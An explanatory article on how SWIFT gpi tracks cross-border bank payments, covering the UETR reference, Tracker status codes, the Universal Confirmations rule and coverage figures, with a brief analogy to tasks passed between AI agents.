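# SWIFT gpi payment tracking and what it suggests for AI agents that transact across organisations

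## What is SWIFT gpi, and what could banks not see before it?

SWIFT gpi (global payments innovation) is a set of rules and software tools that banks use to follow a cross-border payment from the sender's bank to the recipient's account. SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative owned by its member banks, runs the network over which banks send each other payment instructions. It launched gpi in January 2017. *SWIFT gpi data indicate drivers of fast cross-border payments* (Nilsson, Bouther and colleagues, 2022) reported that more than 4,200 banks were using it.

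Before gpi, a bank that sent money abroad usually could not track it once the next bank took over. This was because of how banks pay each other across borders.

### Why a payment needs intermediaries

Two banks can easily settle a payment between their customers if one holds an account with the other. Many pairs of banks have no such account and rely on correspondent banking. The Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures, a committee of central banks, defines this in *Correspondent banking* (2016) as an arrangement in which one bank holds deposits owned by other banks and makes payments for them.

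Suppose a customer of Bank A wants to pay a customer of Bank C in another country. A and C have no accounts with each other, but both have one at Bank B. A takes the money out of its customer's account and sends B a message asking it to pay C. B lowers the balance of A's account on its books, raises the balance of C's account by the same sum, and sends C a message of its own. C then credits its customer. Nothing has physically travelled. Three banks have changed entries in their own ledgers, on the strength of two messages. (If B and C both belong to the same payment system, B can settle with C through that system instead.)

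SWIFT carries payment messages but does not hold funds or manage customers' accounts (SWIFT, *Driving a payments revolution*, 2020). So even a message that has reached C does not prove that the recipient can spend the money. C may still need to run compliance checks, or may process payments in batches at fixed hours. The payer cares about the final entry, which C makes in its own ledger, where A cannot see it.

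Most chains are short. SWIFT found in 2020 that 27.4% of payments went directly from the first bank to the last, 43.2% passed through one intermediary, 20.2% through two and 9.2% through more than two. Nilsson and colleagues put the share with three or more intermediaries below 1%. The figures probably differ because Nilsson and colleagues left out payments within a single banking group, to which SWIFT attributes many of its longest chains. Even one intermediary is enough to hide a payment, because A has a contract and an account with B but may have neither with C.

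### Serial and cover payments

A bank traditionally instructs another bank to pay a customer by sending a SWIFT message called the MT 103 (the newer equivalent is the pacs.008). Banks can route this message in two ways.

In a serial payment, each bank in the chain settles with the next as it passes on the MT 103 payment instruction, so the instruction and the money arrive together. The recipient's bank does not know a payment is coming until the last intermediary has processed it.

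In a cover payment, the sender's bank sends the MT 103 directly to the recipient's bank and moves the money separately, using a second message that goes through the correspondents. The Global Treasurer's *SWIFT Message MT202 COV* (2009) gives an example. Mr Big tells his bank in Brussels to pay US$10,500 to Mr Small, who banks in London, for invoice 1234. The Brussels bank sends the London bank an MT 103 with the reference 090525/123COV. It also sends its New York correspondent a cover message, the MT 202 COV, asking it to put the dollars into the London bank's account at another New York bank. The cover message has its own reference, 090525/124COV, so the payment of one invoice has two references.

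The London bank knows early that money is due, which is one reason bankers generally regard the cover method as faster. But it never receives the cover message. According to the Payments Market Practice Group's *Market Practice Guidelines for use of the MT 202 COV* (2017), it gets only a notice that its account has been credited, and it must match that notice to the MT 103. Until the notice comes, it can make Mr Small wait or credit him on trust. The Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures notes that competition can push banks to credit customers on trust, especially large corporate ones. The London bank then bears the risk that a bank in New York will freeze the dollars because of sanctions.

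The same guidelines set out what should happen when a cover payment runs late. The bank holding it up should notify the previous bank in the cover chain, and each bank should pass the notice back until it reaches the Brussels bank, which should then warn the London bank. The Payments Market Practice Group suggested a standard keyword for "delay" in these notices and advised against giving a specific reason, so the London bank would learn of the delay but not its cause.

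Until 2009 banks sent cover payments with a plain interbank message, the MT 202, which had no room for details of the payer and the recipient. An intermediary bank could handle one without knowing that it was for a customer's payment, and so could not screen the customers against sanctions lists. The MT 202 COV fixed this by adding a copy of the customer details, but it still did not let anyone see how far the payment had got.

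### What went missing along the chain

Payments were hard to trace partly because banks along the chain used different reference numbers. Citi's *ISO 20022* guide explains that the sender's reference on an MT message is point-to-point, meaning that it identifies the instruction between one bank and the next. Interbank messages did have a field for quoting a related reference, but banks also used it for other things, such as foreign-exchange deals, so a bank could not assume that a number there referred to a customer's payment.

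This made even a simple question slow to answer. Say Mr Small complains that nothing has arrived. His bank first has to ask its counterparty whether anyone sent the payment. If so, the sending bank passes an enquiry along the correspondents until one of them finds the payment and explains the delay. The answer returns along the chain to the sending bank, which passes it to Mr Small's bank, which tells him. SWIFT says these emails and phone calls could take "days or even weeks". *Towards frictionless cross-border payments* (2018), a paper Citi produced with SWIFT, gives a shorter range of hours or days. Both companies were promoting gpi, and neither published a distribution of the times. SWIFT also concedes that only a very small share of payments ever led to an investigation, so the burden came from the work each case took.

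The sender also had no consistent way to find out which banks had deducted fees, or how much. Each intermediary on a serial payment typically takes its fee out of the sum it passes on, so the recipient gets less than the payer sent. If Mr Big's US$10,500 had gone serially through two banks that each kept US$20, Mr Small would have received US$10,460 and had to work out whether his customer had underpaid. Market practice is for banks to deduct nothing from a cover payment, but SWIFT (2018) acknowledged that some did because they saw the cover as part of a commercial transaction.

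The sender also got no proof that the money had arrived. SWIFT and Citi called correspondent banking an "open loop system", meaning that instructions went out and no standard report came back. Tomas Moberg, a manager at the Nordic bank Nordea, told FinTech Futures, in *Swift GPI hailed a success by trial banks*, that with a cross-border payment "you've no idea where it is". This could delay a business's orders as well as its bookkeeping, since some suppliers release goods or start production only once they have been paid.

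Bruno, Denecker and Leibbrandt (2025), in *Looking back at 'A Vision for the Future of Cross-border Payments'*, recall that cross-border payments in 2018 were still opaque, often slow and unpredictable in cost, and they cite an average cost of US$25–35 per payment from that time. Gottfried Leibbrandt was SWIFT's chief executive when gpi began, so he has some interest in making the earlier service look bad. But Euromoney, a trade publication, also called the service that customers had received "slow, expensive and opaque".

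### What gpi commits banks to

SWIFT said in 2016 that it would keep the existing payment rails and add an information layer on top, because rebuilding the system would take too long and cost too much. Under gpi, money still moves through the same accounts at the same correspondent banks.

The novelty was a common rulebook. Correspondent banking rests on agreements between pairs of banks. A bank that joins gpi signs up to a multilateral service level agreement, which means that it owes the same standard of service to every other participant, including banks with which it has no account. The rulebook contains four commitments:

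- The recipient's bank makes the money available on the same business day, provided that the payment reaches it before its cut-off time.
- Banks report the payment's status as it moves, and the last bank confirms when it has credited the recipient's account.
- Each bank discloses the fees it deducts.
- Banks pass on the remittance information, the text that explains what a payment is for (such as "invoice 1234"), without altering it.

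The original announcement, SWIFT's *Delivering a new standard in cross-border payments* (2015), promised "transparency and predictability of fees", but by 2018 the wording of the commitments no longer included predictability. This matters to a payer because a bank can meet the fee commitment by showing what it took, without having quoted a price beforehand. In July 2018 SWIFT still listed calculating fees in advance among the ideas it wanted to explore.

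Three tools support the rulebook. The Tracker is a central database that records the status of each payment under a unique end-to-end transaction reference (UETR), which stays the same on every message about that payment. The Observer is a dashboard that shows how well each bank follows the rules. The Directory lists the gpi members, what each can handle, and their cut-off times.

SWIFT aimed the first version of gpi at payments between businesses. In September 2025, SWIFT and a coalition of banks launched a framework that extends gpi's core principles to cross-border retail payments (Deutsche Bank, 2026).

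### Why SWIFT and its banks acted in 2015

SWIFT announced the initiative on 10 December 2015. Under the headline *Swift bids to save correspondent banks from extinction*, the news site Finextra wrote that blockchain startups had "stung" SWIFT into action. It cited Ripple, a company that wanted to use a distributed ledger (a record that many parties keep jointly) to remove middlemen from international payments, and R3, a blockchain consortium that had recruited 30 global banks.

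SWIFT gave a different account in September 2016. It described gpi as an answer to "new digital entrants" but said its true origin was the banks' wish to serve business customers better. The two accounts are compatible. Customers did want better service. When gpi went live, the Spanish bank BBVA said in SWIFT's announcement that its customers were demanding speed, clearer fees and traceability. But these complaints were already old, so they explain the content of the four commitments better than why the banks agreed to them in 2015. Finextra's account explains the timing more convincingly.

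The banks also had a lot of income to protect. Cross-border payments make up about a sixth of the value of all transactions but bring in 27% of the revenue, up to US$200 billion a year, according to Bruno, Denecker and Leibbrandt.

Banks joined quickly. SWIFT's *Major banks around the world take action* (2016) counted 45 participants in January. By April there were 51, and 21 of them had started a pilot, including Citi, JPMorgan Chase, Barclays, Bank of China and Nordea. By September more than 80 banks had signed up, accounting for over 71% of SWIFT's cross-border payments. SWIFT could therefore cover most of this traffic by persuading fewer than a hundred of its roughly 11,000 member institutions.

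Several banks in the gpi pilot were hedging by also working with Ripple. Finextra's *Swift beware Ripple signs banks to global payments steering group* names Bank of America Merrill Lynch, UniCredit, Standard Chartered and Royal Bank of Canada as founding members of a group set up to use Ripple's technology. Finextra's *Ripple rudely gatecrashes Sibos party* reported that Ripple advertised a transfer of US$1,000 from a Canadian bank to a German one in eight seconds, compared with the usual two to six business days.

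Blockchain did not become the threat that banks had feared. EuroFinance's *More than just ripples in SWIFT's pond* pointed out in 2018 that none of the new systems ran on a true Bitcoin-style blockchain and that all of them still relied partly on existing payment systems. In 2025, Bruno, Denecker and Leibbrandt wrote that blockchain had not become the global standard for payments. By then, fear of it had helped bring competing banks under one rulebook, with one database to report to. This interests people who study AI agents (AI systems that order, negotiate or pay on someone's behalf) because a task passed between agents run by rival companies could drop out of sight, much as a payment between banks could. This is an analogy and does not come from any banking source.

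## How does one reference give every bank the same view of a payment?

With the UETR, a bank can look up a payment in the Tracker instead of sending an enquiry along the chain. The Tracker fills in part of the record from payment messages that cross SWIFT's network. Banks report the rest, including whether the recipient has the money.

### The reference and how it travels

A UETR consists of 32 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f) in five groups, separated by hyphens. SWIFT's *How payment market infrastructures can support gpi payments* gives this example:

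`eb6305c9-1f7f-49de-aed0-16487c27b42d`

For the UETR, SWIFT adopted version 4 of the universally unique identifier (UUID), an existing format that programmers use to label many kinds of things. In this version the third group always begins with 4 and the fourth with 8, 9, a or b, and software picks the remaining digits at random. That leaves 122 random bits, or about 5 × 10³⁶ possible references. A bank can therefore create a UETR without asking SWIFT for one, with a negligible chance that another bank will ever create the same one. The digits have no meaning, so nobody can tell from a UETR who is paying, how much, or through which bank.

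In an MT message, the UETR goes in field 121 of the user header, a block that comes before the message text. Each bank's own reference stays in the text, so banks could keep their internal numbering when they added the UETR. This was much easier than agreeing on a common numbering system.

Originally, the first gpi bank in the chain created the UETR. Now any bank that originates a payment on SWIFT must create one, whether or not it has joined gpi, according to Swift's *What is a Unique End-to-end Transaction Reference (UETR)?*. A company can also create the UETR and put it in the payment order it sends to its bank. Each later bank must copy the UETR into the message it sends on and not generate a new one.

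Banks did not always follow these rules. SWIFT (2021) announced that from November 2021 its network would refuse an MT 103 if the same sender had already used the UETR in another MT 103. SWIFT had postponed this check after a trial revealed cases that the original design did not cover. The final version lets a bank reuse a UETR only to resend a payment with the same amount and currency, to return the money, or to send a received payment onward by a different route. A few months before the deadline, SWIFT (2021) told software suppliers that banks' systems had improved but were still "very far from a zero defect".

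The check would not catch an intermediary that wrongly replaced the UETR, because the new reference would look like the start of a new payment. The Tracker would then hold two records for one payment, and the sender's bank would be following the one that was no longer being updated.

### Which rules apply

A gpi bank also enters a three-digit code in field 111, next to the UETR, to show which gpi service it is using. The code 001 stands for a customer payment, 002 for a request to stop or recall one, and 004 for a transfer between banks on their own account. The receiving bank uses the code to determine which part of the gpi rulebook to follow. Only gpi members may fill in the field, and SWIFT's network rejects any other bank's message that includes it.

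When a gpi bank sends a payment through an intermediary that has not joined gpi, the intermediary must pass on the UETR but leave field 111 blank. The next bank can still report on the payment, and the Tracker can still record the report, but the gpi service commitments no longer cover the rest of the route. SWIFT could later extend tracking to banks that had never signed the gpi agreement because it had put the payment's identity and the bank's obligations in separate fields.

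### What the Tracker reads and what banks report

When an intermediary forwards an MT 103 over SWIFT, the Tracker updates the payment's status from the message itself, so the intermediary does not have to send a separate status report. Oracle's *Outbound gCCT Confirmations*, part of the manual for a payment program it sells to banks, explains that the program sends no report in this case because the Tracker generates one from the forwarded message.

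The last bank sends no message over the network when it credits its customer, so it has to report the credit separately. It must also report if it rejects the payment or puts it on hold.

A bank may also forward a payment through a domestic system outside SWIFT, such as Fedwire, the US Federal Reserve's system for large payments. The Fedwire message can carry the UETR, but the Tracker cannot read it there. In this case Oracle's program does send a report, as soon as Fedwire acknowledges the outgoing message (Oracle's *Outbound gpi Confirmations*).

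The Tracker therefore has direct evidence of which bank sent an instruction to which bank over SWIFT, when, and for how much. It can also check an intermediary's fee. If a message for US$10,000 went in and one for US$9,980 came out, the intermediary kept US$20, whatever it wrote in the charges field. Currency conversion makes this harder, because the bank may take part of its income through the exchange rate. But an instruction is a promise about ledger entries, and the Tracker does not observe those entries at any bank.

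The Tracker relies entirely on the last bank's reports for what happens inside that bank, including whether and when it credited the payment, what fee it charged and why any delay occurred.

Swift describes the UETR as "a single source of truth for a payment". That is fair for the payment's identity, but the Tracker's record of the credit is a single copy of what the last bank reported. According to Swift, when a bank submits an update through Swift's programming interface, the Tracker validates it and sends an immediate reply showing whether the update went through. This can catch a malformed report, but the Tracker cannot compare the report with the recipient's account.

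The reported time of a credit may also be inaccurate. Mambu Payments' *Swift GPI tracking*, a guide from another software supplier, reproduces a complete report of a €11.56 credit, in which the time of the credit and the time the program created the report are identical to the millisecond. The program probably filled in both from the same clock, so the "time of credit" may be the time of the report. The two may have been only seconds apart in this sample, but they would be hours apart at a bank that credits a payment in the morning and reports it in the evening.

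### The status codes

Oracle's *SWIFT gpi Static Preferences* sets out the short list of codes that reports use. ACSP means the payment is still in progress, and a second code gives the reason.

| Code | Meaning | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| ACSP/G000 | Passed on to a gpi bank | Forwarded message, or the bank's report if it used another network |
| ACSP/G001 | Passed on to a bank outside gpi | Forwarded message, or the bank's report if it used another network |
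| ACSP/G002 | Credit may not be confirmed the same day | Bank's report |
| ACSP/G003 | Waiting for documents or other information | Bank's report |
| ACSP/G004 | Waiting for the funds | Bank's report |
| ACCC | Recipient's account credited | Bank's report |
| RJCT | Rejected | Bank's report |

The code for a completed credit used to be ACSC. This was confusing because ISO 20022, the standard behind the newer payment messages, uses ACSC for the other end of the payment. SWIFT's *Change Request for the update of an External Code Set* (2020) defines it as completed settlement on the debtor's (payer's) account. SWIFT had asked for a separate code, ACCC, in March 2017, two months after gpi went live. Its *Change Request for the update of an External Code Set* (2017) explained that the last bank in a chain might need to confirm a credit to the banks before it, and gave gpi as an example. The committee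 in charge accepted ACCC for the next quarterly release of the code list.

gpi itself took longer to switch. SWIFT's *Observer Insights Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, which dates from around the beginning of 2018, still gave ACSC as the code for a credited payment. Swift's *Universal confirmations*, its current guidance for banks, uses ACCC. The change in gpi therefore came some time after the new code existed, and anyone reading older gpi records should treat ACSC as a report that the recipient had been paid.

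Some of the other codes can arrive hours after the events they report. Oracle's program sends G002, G003 and G004 from a job that runs at the end of the day. If a bank puts a payment on hold at ten in the morning, the sender's bank may see only that the payment has arrived there, and not learn of the hold until evening.

The status code RJCT (rejected) covers cases that are very different for the payer. According to Oracle's *SWIFT gpi/Universal Confirmation Message Generation*, the program sends RJCT both when a bank cancels a payment and when it seizes the money under sanctions. After an ordinary rejection the payer can expect a refund, but seized money may stay frozen for years. The bank can include a reason code with the rejection, but Oracle's standard list has no code for sanctions, though it has one for "not specified".

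Suppliers also interpret the codes differently. Mambu Payments uses G003 for any payment that a bank has received and is still processing, whereas SWIFT uses it to mean that the bank is waiting for documents. A payer who sees G003 might therefore look for an invoice that nobody has requested.

Tracking can continue after a bank reports the code G001. Convera, which makes international payments for businesses, explains G001 to customers in its *API Suite* (2022) as a transfer to a non-gpi bank that "cannot be tracked". That was largely true when gpi began, but since November 2020 banks outside gpi have also had to report what happened to the customer payments they receive over SWIFT. In a sample record from Mambu Payments, one bank reports G001 and another reports the credit 25 hours later. Tracking can still end at G001 if the payment has left SWIFT.

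### How the Directory sets expectations

To choose between G000 and G001, the Tracker checks whether the next bank has agreed to handle this payment under gpi rules. It looks up the bank in the Directory by its bank identifier code (BIC), its address on SWIFT. The entry gives a cut-off time for each combination of currency and channel that the bank handles under gpi.

A gpi member might offer the service for euros but not for dollars. If an intermediary forwards a dollar payment to that bank, the Tracker records G001, just as it would for a bank that had never joined.

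A bank's deadline for a status update depends on its cut-off time. According to SWIFT's FAQ, a bank that receives a payment before its cut-off has until midnight, local time, to report. If the payment arrives later, the bank has until the end of the next business day. Weekends and bank holidays do not count, and a bank that needs an extra day or two for some currency can say so in the Directory. If the payer has asked for a later payment date, the deadline moves to that date.

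Banks supply their own Directory entries, so each bank has some influence over the deadlines that apply to it. An early cut-off gives a bank more time, but every other member can see that it offers a slower service. If a bank has published no cut-off for a currency, SWIFT does not measure its speed on payments in that currency.

Before sending a payment, banks use the same information to find a route on which every bank supports gpi and to decide whether to mark the payment as gpi. Oracle's *Generic Wires ISO* shows that they still do this with the newer pacs.008 messages. When a payment leaves over a non-SWIFT system, the sending bank has to look up the next bank itself and tell the Tracker whether to expect gpi treatment. SWIFT (2019) made members responsible for using the latest version of the Directory, which it updated monthly. A bank with an old copy could send a payment to a branch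 that had since left the service.

### A payment of US$10,000

In this invented example, a customer of Bank A sends US$10,000 to a customer of Bank C through Bank B. All three banks belong to gpi and handle dollars under it, and C's cut-off for dollars is 15:00. The payer has chosen shared charges, so B and C deduct their fees from the payment. Times are local to C. The UETR is SWIFT's own example, shortened to its first group of characters.

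| Time | What happens | Message | Bank's own reference | UETR | Status | Amount remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 09:15 | A instructs B | MT 103 | A-48213 | eb6305c9… | ACSP | US$10,000 |
| Mon 11:40 | B keeps US$20 and instructs C | MT 103 | B-7705 | eb6305c9… | ACSP/G000 | US$9,980 |
| Mon 18:00 | C reports that it needs a document | MT 199 | C-5518 | eb6305c9… | ACSP/G003 | US$9,980 |
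| Tue 10:20 | C keeps US$15, credits its customer and reports | MT 199 | C-5518 | eb6305c9… | ACCC | US$9,965 |

The Tracker opens the record when A sends its message at 09:15. At 11:40 it reads B's message to C, finds C listed in the Directory as a gpi bank for dollars, and records G000. B does not send a separate report. C has received the payment before its cut-off, so it must send an update by midnight.

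C cannot credit the money until its compliance staff have seen the invoice. C's report at 18:00 meets the deadline even though its customer has not received the money. Bank A can see that the payment is at C and why it has stopped, so A can ask its own customer for the invoice that evening instead of waiting for a complaint and then tracing the payment from bank to bank. Before gpi, A would have seen only the first row of the table.

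On Tuesday morning C reports the credit, and the Tracker notifies the banks earlier in the chain. A can tell its customer that US$9,965 arrived after B deducted US$20 and C deducted US$15. The recipient can now see that the missing US$35 went to banks and that the customer did not underpay.

The evidence for B's fee is stronger than the evidence for C's. B's US$20 fee appears in its message to C and matches the difference between the two payment instructions. The only evidence for C's US$15 fee is C's own report. If C had not been a gpi member, it would have had to report the credit but could have left out the deduction, as SWIFT's *Unlocking payment confirmations for all* explains. If the payer had agreed to cover all the charges, C should have credited the full US$10,000. SWIFT checks this by comparing the amount in the last bank's report with the amount in the instruction.

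The example uses MT messages because their field numbers are easier to follow. Since 22 November 2025 banks have had to send each other such instructions in ISO 20022 format, according to East & Partners' *swift iso20022 goes live as deadline passes* (2025). Instead of an MT 103, A and B would now send a pacs.008 with the same UETR.

### How a cover payment stays attached to its instruction

In a cover payment, such as the one from Mr Big in Brussels to Mr Small in London, the shared reference also has to link the instruction and the cover message, which had different references.

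With gpi, the Brussels bank puts the same UETR in the MT 103 it sends to the London bank and the MT 202 COV it sends to its correspondent in New York. It sends both no later than the day the money is due. The correspondent forwards the cover to the New York bank where the London bank has an account. That bank credits the account and reports the credit to the Tracker, which notifies the London bank. Under the 2019 rules, the London bank must then credit Mr Small immediately.

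If London is ready before the dollars arrive, it reports G004 for the instruction, meaning it is waiting for the funds. Brussels can look up the cover under the same UETR and see which New York bank has it. The instruction and the cover can have different statuses at the same time, and banks report them in separate message types, an MT 199 for the instruction and an MT 299 for the cover. According to Oracle's *Outbound gCOV Confirmations*, a bank that reports passing the cover to another gpi bank must also name that bank.

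This works best if the correspondents in the middle also take part. According to SWIFT's figures, banks sent 74% of cover payments on its network under gpi in October 2020, and 78% about a year later. The London bank still relies on a report from New York that the dollars are in its account, but it can check the account itself.

### Five ways to send a report

The Tracker's record of a payment is complete only if the last bank in the chain reports to it, and that bank may be small and receive only a few foreign payments a week. A large bank can connect its payment software directly to the Tracker, but doing so could cost a small bank more than it earns from foreign payments. SWIFT therefore offered several ways to report.

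Reporting started with the MT 199, a free-text message that banks could already send without a new connection to SWIFT. The bank addresses it to the Tracker and writes the report in a fixed order: the time, the status code, the reporting bank, the next bank if there is one, the amount, and any exchange rate and deductions. Because the message is officially free text, SWIFT's network does not check the content against any rules, as the specification from ISO 20022 confirms. A bank may therefore learn of a format error only when the Tracker sends back an alert. Intercope's *BOX gpi Universal Confirmations* describes a commercial program that checks reports for such errors before they go out and queues faulty ones for staff to correct.

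An application programming interface (API) lets a bank's software update the Tracker directly and get an immediate response. It also lets a bank report on behalf of a subsidiary. The disadvantage is that the bank may have to install an extra component, though by October 2020 SWIFT was providing the necessary tools free to all banks.

SWIFT also created an ISO 20022 message, the trck.001, for this purpose. It has a labelled field for each piece of information, so software does not have to interpret lines of text. A bank can use it to report on payments in either the old or the new format. SWIFT advised banks to move away from the MT 199 before November 2025, after which it would add no new functions to that channel.

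The remaining two channels suited smaller banks best. With the first, a batch file, the bank exports a table of its processed payments at the end of the day, and its SWIFT software turns each row into a Tracker update. Swift says this requires no IT development because most payment programs can already export such a table. This may not be true for every bank, since Swift also tells banks to check whether their program can produce the required format. The second is the Basic Tracker, a free website where an employee looks up a payment and enters the outcome by hand.

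SWIFT also put some pressure on software suppliers. To get its gpi certificate in 2019, a supplier had to keep its charges affordable "even to smaller end users", and SWIFT could refuse any that did not. It also asked certified suppliers to provide the new reporting functions to all their customers, including banks outside gpi.

The cheaper channels made it possible to ask every bank for a report, but they made some reports slower. Under the rules for all banks, a report is on time if it arrives within two business days of the payment date. A small bank could credit a supplier on Monday morning and enter the credit by hand on Wednesday. Until then, the payer's bank would still see the payment as in progress.

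## How did tracking become compulsory for every bank?

SWIFT began with banks that chose to join gpi and paid for it, then required two things of all the others. Since November 2018, every bank has had to put a UETR on its payment instructions, and since November 2020, every bank that receives a customer payment over SWIFT has had to report the outcome. Both requirements came with the yearly update of SWIFT's message formats, which banks must adopt to keep using the network.

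### Volunteers and the gap they left

The Tracker opened in May 2017, four months after gpi went live, and at first only gpi members could use it. By March 2018 more than 150 banks had signed up. According to Swift (2018), these banks accounted for over 78% of its cross-border payments traffic, yet only 10% of the traffic went through gpi.

Part of the difference was probably delay, because a bank can sign a contract long before its systems are ready. But gpi also needs members at both ends of a payment. If members send 80% of all payments and receive 80% of them, and are no more likely to pay each other than anyone else, then only 64% of payments have members at both ends (0.8 × 0.8). In another 16%, a member sends money to a bank outside gpi, so the sender has paid for tracking and still does not learn the outcome. In practice, large banks do a lot of business with each other, which helped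 gpi on busy routes. Between the United States and China, gpi already carried more than 25% of payments when its overall share was 10%.

The Tracker relies on the last bank in the chain to report a payment's outcome. If that bank does not report, none of the other banks can see the outcome in the Tracker, however promptly they have reported.

That bank was often a small one with little reason to join, because it would have had to pay for gpi and do the reporting while the benefit went mainly to the payer and the payer's bank. Hils (2020), in *Is Payment Transparency Finally Here?*, recalled that many smaller banks did not subscribe because gpi was optional and cost money, and called payments to them a "gap in the chain". Hils runs the payments division of StoneX, which sends money abroad for aid organisations and so often deals with such banks.

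Use of gpi nevertheless grew fast, reaching 25% of SWIFT's cross-border traffic by about May 2018, according to a SWIFT announcement on the news site FF News. Only about 15 more banks had joined since March, so existing members must have moved a lot of traffic to gpi within weeks, unless SWIFT had changed how it counted.

### A reference on every payment

On 18 November 2018 SWIFT began to require a UETR in all payment instructions between its 11,000 customers, whether or not they belonged to gpi. Until then a gpi bank could track only its gpi payments. Afterwards it could track every payment instruction it sent over SWIFT, up to the point where a bank along the way passed the payment on outside the network.

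The rule also gave banks more reason to join gpi, because a bank outside it now had to handle the reference but could not yet use it to look anything up. Navinder Duggal of the Singaporean bank DBS, an early member, said in SWIFT's announcement that the change would "drive more banks to join". By March 2019 more than 480 banking groups had signed up, according to SWIFT. Membership was growing before the rule, so it is hard to say how many joined because of it.

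SWIFT could impose the reference on every bank because it controls the message formats. It updates them each year in its standards release, and banks have to support the changes by a fixed date in November. SWIFT's central system checks every MT message against the current rules and rejects any that fail, so a bank that ignores the release may be unable to send payments. Banks can decline a service such as gpi, so SWIFT had needed each volunteer to sign up. The standards release let it bind thousands of banks on a single date.

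### What the network can check by machine

SWIFT automatically checks only some of the rules in the standards release. If a message breaks a network-validated rule, the central system refuses to deliver it. Usage rules are also mandatory, but the network does not check them, so a bank that breaks one receives no error code.

Software can instantly check whether a payment has a correctly formatted UETR. If the UETR is missing, SWIFT can stop the payment before it reaches anyone, which gives the sender an immediate reason to fix the problem.

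A confirmation is much harder to enforce because it is due after the payment has arrived, when the network has no message to refuse. SWIFT can later detect a missing or late confirmation by checking its records of the original instruction, but it cannot tell whether a confirmation is true.

The 2018 standards release changed what the network would accept. The 2020 release mainly turned reporting from a term in an optional contract into an obligation for every bank on the network. Compliance still depended on each bank's effort and on how SWIFT treated banks that fell short.

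Swift had measured each bank's compliance with the confirmation rule since May 2020, at first showing the result only to the bank itself. Hils wrote in December 2020 that no automated mechanism existed to validate that banks had confirmed every payment, and that until mid-2021 everyone would rely on banks adopting the rule voluntarily. Given Swift's measurements, this is right only if it means that no machine could force a bank to report.

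### A free way to report, and then the duty to use it

SWIFT could hardly require banks to report to a database they had to pay to use. In April 2019 it began a pilot of the Basic Tracker, its free website for manual reports, and opened the site to all banks that November. At the same time it let banks outside gpi send reports by MT 199 or through its programming interface. For a year it encouraged banks to report but did not require it.

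The free Basic Tracker gives a bank less than the paid gpi service does. Aite Group, a research firm, explained in a paper that Basic Tracker users cannot see a payment's route through intermediaries, track cover payments or ask for a payment to be stopped. gpi members can also see deductions and exchange rates, and can show a payment's status in their customers' online banking. Aite cited a bank in the Middle East whose customer queries fell by 95% after it began showing payment status this way. The figure comes from a single unnamed bank, and SWIFT commissioned the paper.

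A bank that uses only the free version still reports whether the recipient has been paid, which is what the other banks most need to know. SWIFT had a commercial reason to collect these reports at no charge, since each one made the paid service more useful to its subscribers.

The Universal Confirmations requirement took effect on 22 November 2020. It covers two SWIFT user categories, supervised financial institutions and payment system participants, so an ordinary company with its own SWIFT connection is exempt. It applies separately to each eight-character BIC, so a gpi member had to start confirming payments for any overseas branch that had not joined gpi. Members also had to confirm payments on any route or in any currency they had left out of their gpi service. These exclusions had left gaps in tracking that were less noticeable than those left by banks outside gpi.

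A report must at least identify the bank and give the amount, the currency and the time of the credit or rejection. SWIFT seems to have tightened one part of the rule during 2020. In January, Aite wrote that reporting was recommended when a payment left the SWIFT network. By July, SWIFT listed this report among those that would be mandatory. Had it stayed optional, a bank could have passed a payment into a domestic system without telling the sender.

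### Software suppliers and a central bank

Many banks buy their payment software, so SWIFT also worked through the suppliers. It awards a certificate to programs that pass its gpi tests, and banks often ask for SWIFT certification when they invite suppliers to bid. Support for Universal Confirmations was optional for the certificate in 2019 and required from 2020. SWIFT also wanted suppliers to offer Universal Confirmations in every version of their programs, so that banks on old versions could report automatically without upgrading.

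To qualify for SWIFT certification, a program must be able to read the ledger of the recipient's account. It can then base a confirmation on the actual credit, without relying on an employee to remember to send one. This makes honest mistakes in reports less likely, but the certification doesn't cover how each bank sets up the program.

SWIFT demanded that suppliers keep their fees affordable, but it set no maximum and left suppliers and banks to negotiate the price. A small bank therefore had no set figure to cite in a dispute.

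Suppliers added support for Universal Confirmations early. Aite's paper listed 14 products with this support, dating it to 2019 for 11 of them and 2020 for the other three. Most banks that used these products could therefore have had the function about a year before they needed it, if they installed it.

At least one central bank added its own authority, so banks that might have ignored a notice from SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, also heard from their regulator. In the Central Bank of Nigeria's circular *Compliance With The SWIFT Universal Payment Confirmations* (2020), dated 23 September, its director of banking services reminded all banks in the country to comply fully. He explained how SWIFT would measure them, listed the ways to report and "strongly advised" them to choose one in time for SWIFT's deadline. In October, Nairametrics' *CBN directs banks to confirm Swift transactions within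 2 business days* described the circular as an order, but the circular's wording was milder and the central bank announced no penalty of its own.

### From the old message format to the new one

The November 2020 requirement applied to the MT 103. Banks were due to replace that message with the pacs.008, so a bank that switched formats could have escaped the rule.

SWIFT closed this gap when cross-border payments in the new format began in March 2023. Since then, according to SWIFT's *Strengthen your Universal Confirmations compliance*, banks have had to confirm every pacs.008 within the same two business days, including "multi-format" messages, which carried a copy in the old format for banks that could not yet read the new one. Both formats were in use for more than two and a half years, and banks had to confirm payments in either.

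SWIFT used its control over formats again when it ended that period on 22 November 2025. Banks had years to prepare, but SWIFT did not need each of them to agree to the date.

### How many payments have a confirmed outcome

SWIFT has published several coverage figures that look like one trend but measure different things.

| Period | Share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | 10% | Cross-border traffic on gpi |
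| About May 2018 | 25% | Cross-border traffic on gpi |
| January 2020 | Over 60% | Cross-border payments on gpi |
| September–October 2020 | 48% | Cross-border payments in a study of confirmed credits |
| 2024 | 93% | Payments "fully tracked end-to-end" |
| Spring 2026 | 74% | Payments that the receiving institution marked as complete |

Swift said that by October 2020 "every Swift payment" carried a UETR. That autumn, just before reporting became compulsory, Nilsson and colleagues found confirmed credits for only 48% of cross-border payments by number, or 56% by value. The true share was probably somewhat higher, because they left out payments within a banking group and euro payments within the euro area, whether or not a bank had confirmed them.

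The difference between 48% and 56% means that the payments in their data were about 38% larger on average than the rest. This fits Hils's account. If the banks that did not report were small and mostly received small payments, confirmed payments would tend to be larger.

In *Countdown to 2027*, Ahmed, who heads SWIFT's payments scheme, gives the latest figure for the share of payments with a confirmed outcome, 74%. *G20 goals for enhancing cross-border payments* (Treasury Today, 2026), a SWIFT text from May, gives approximately the same number. About a quarter of payments still had no confirmed outcome more than five years after the deadline.

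Some of these cases do not breach the rule. A bank that rejects a payment, or reports that it has passed it to a domestic system, has complied, even though nobody may ever mark the payment as complete. Hils warned in 2020 that some countries' domestic systems could not technically support a confirmation to the Tracker. The published figures do not separate these cases from those in which a bank fails to report.

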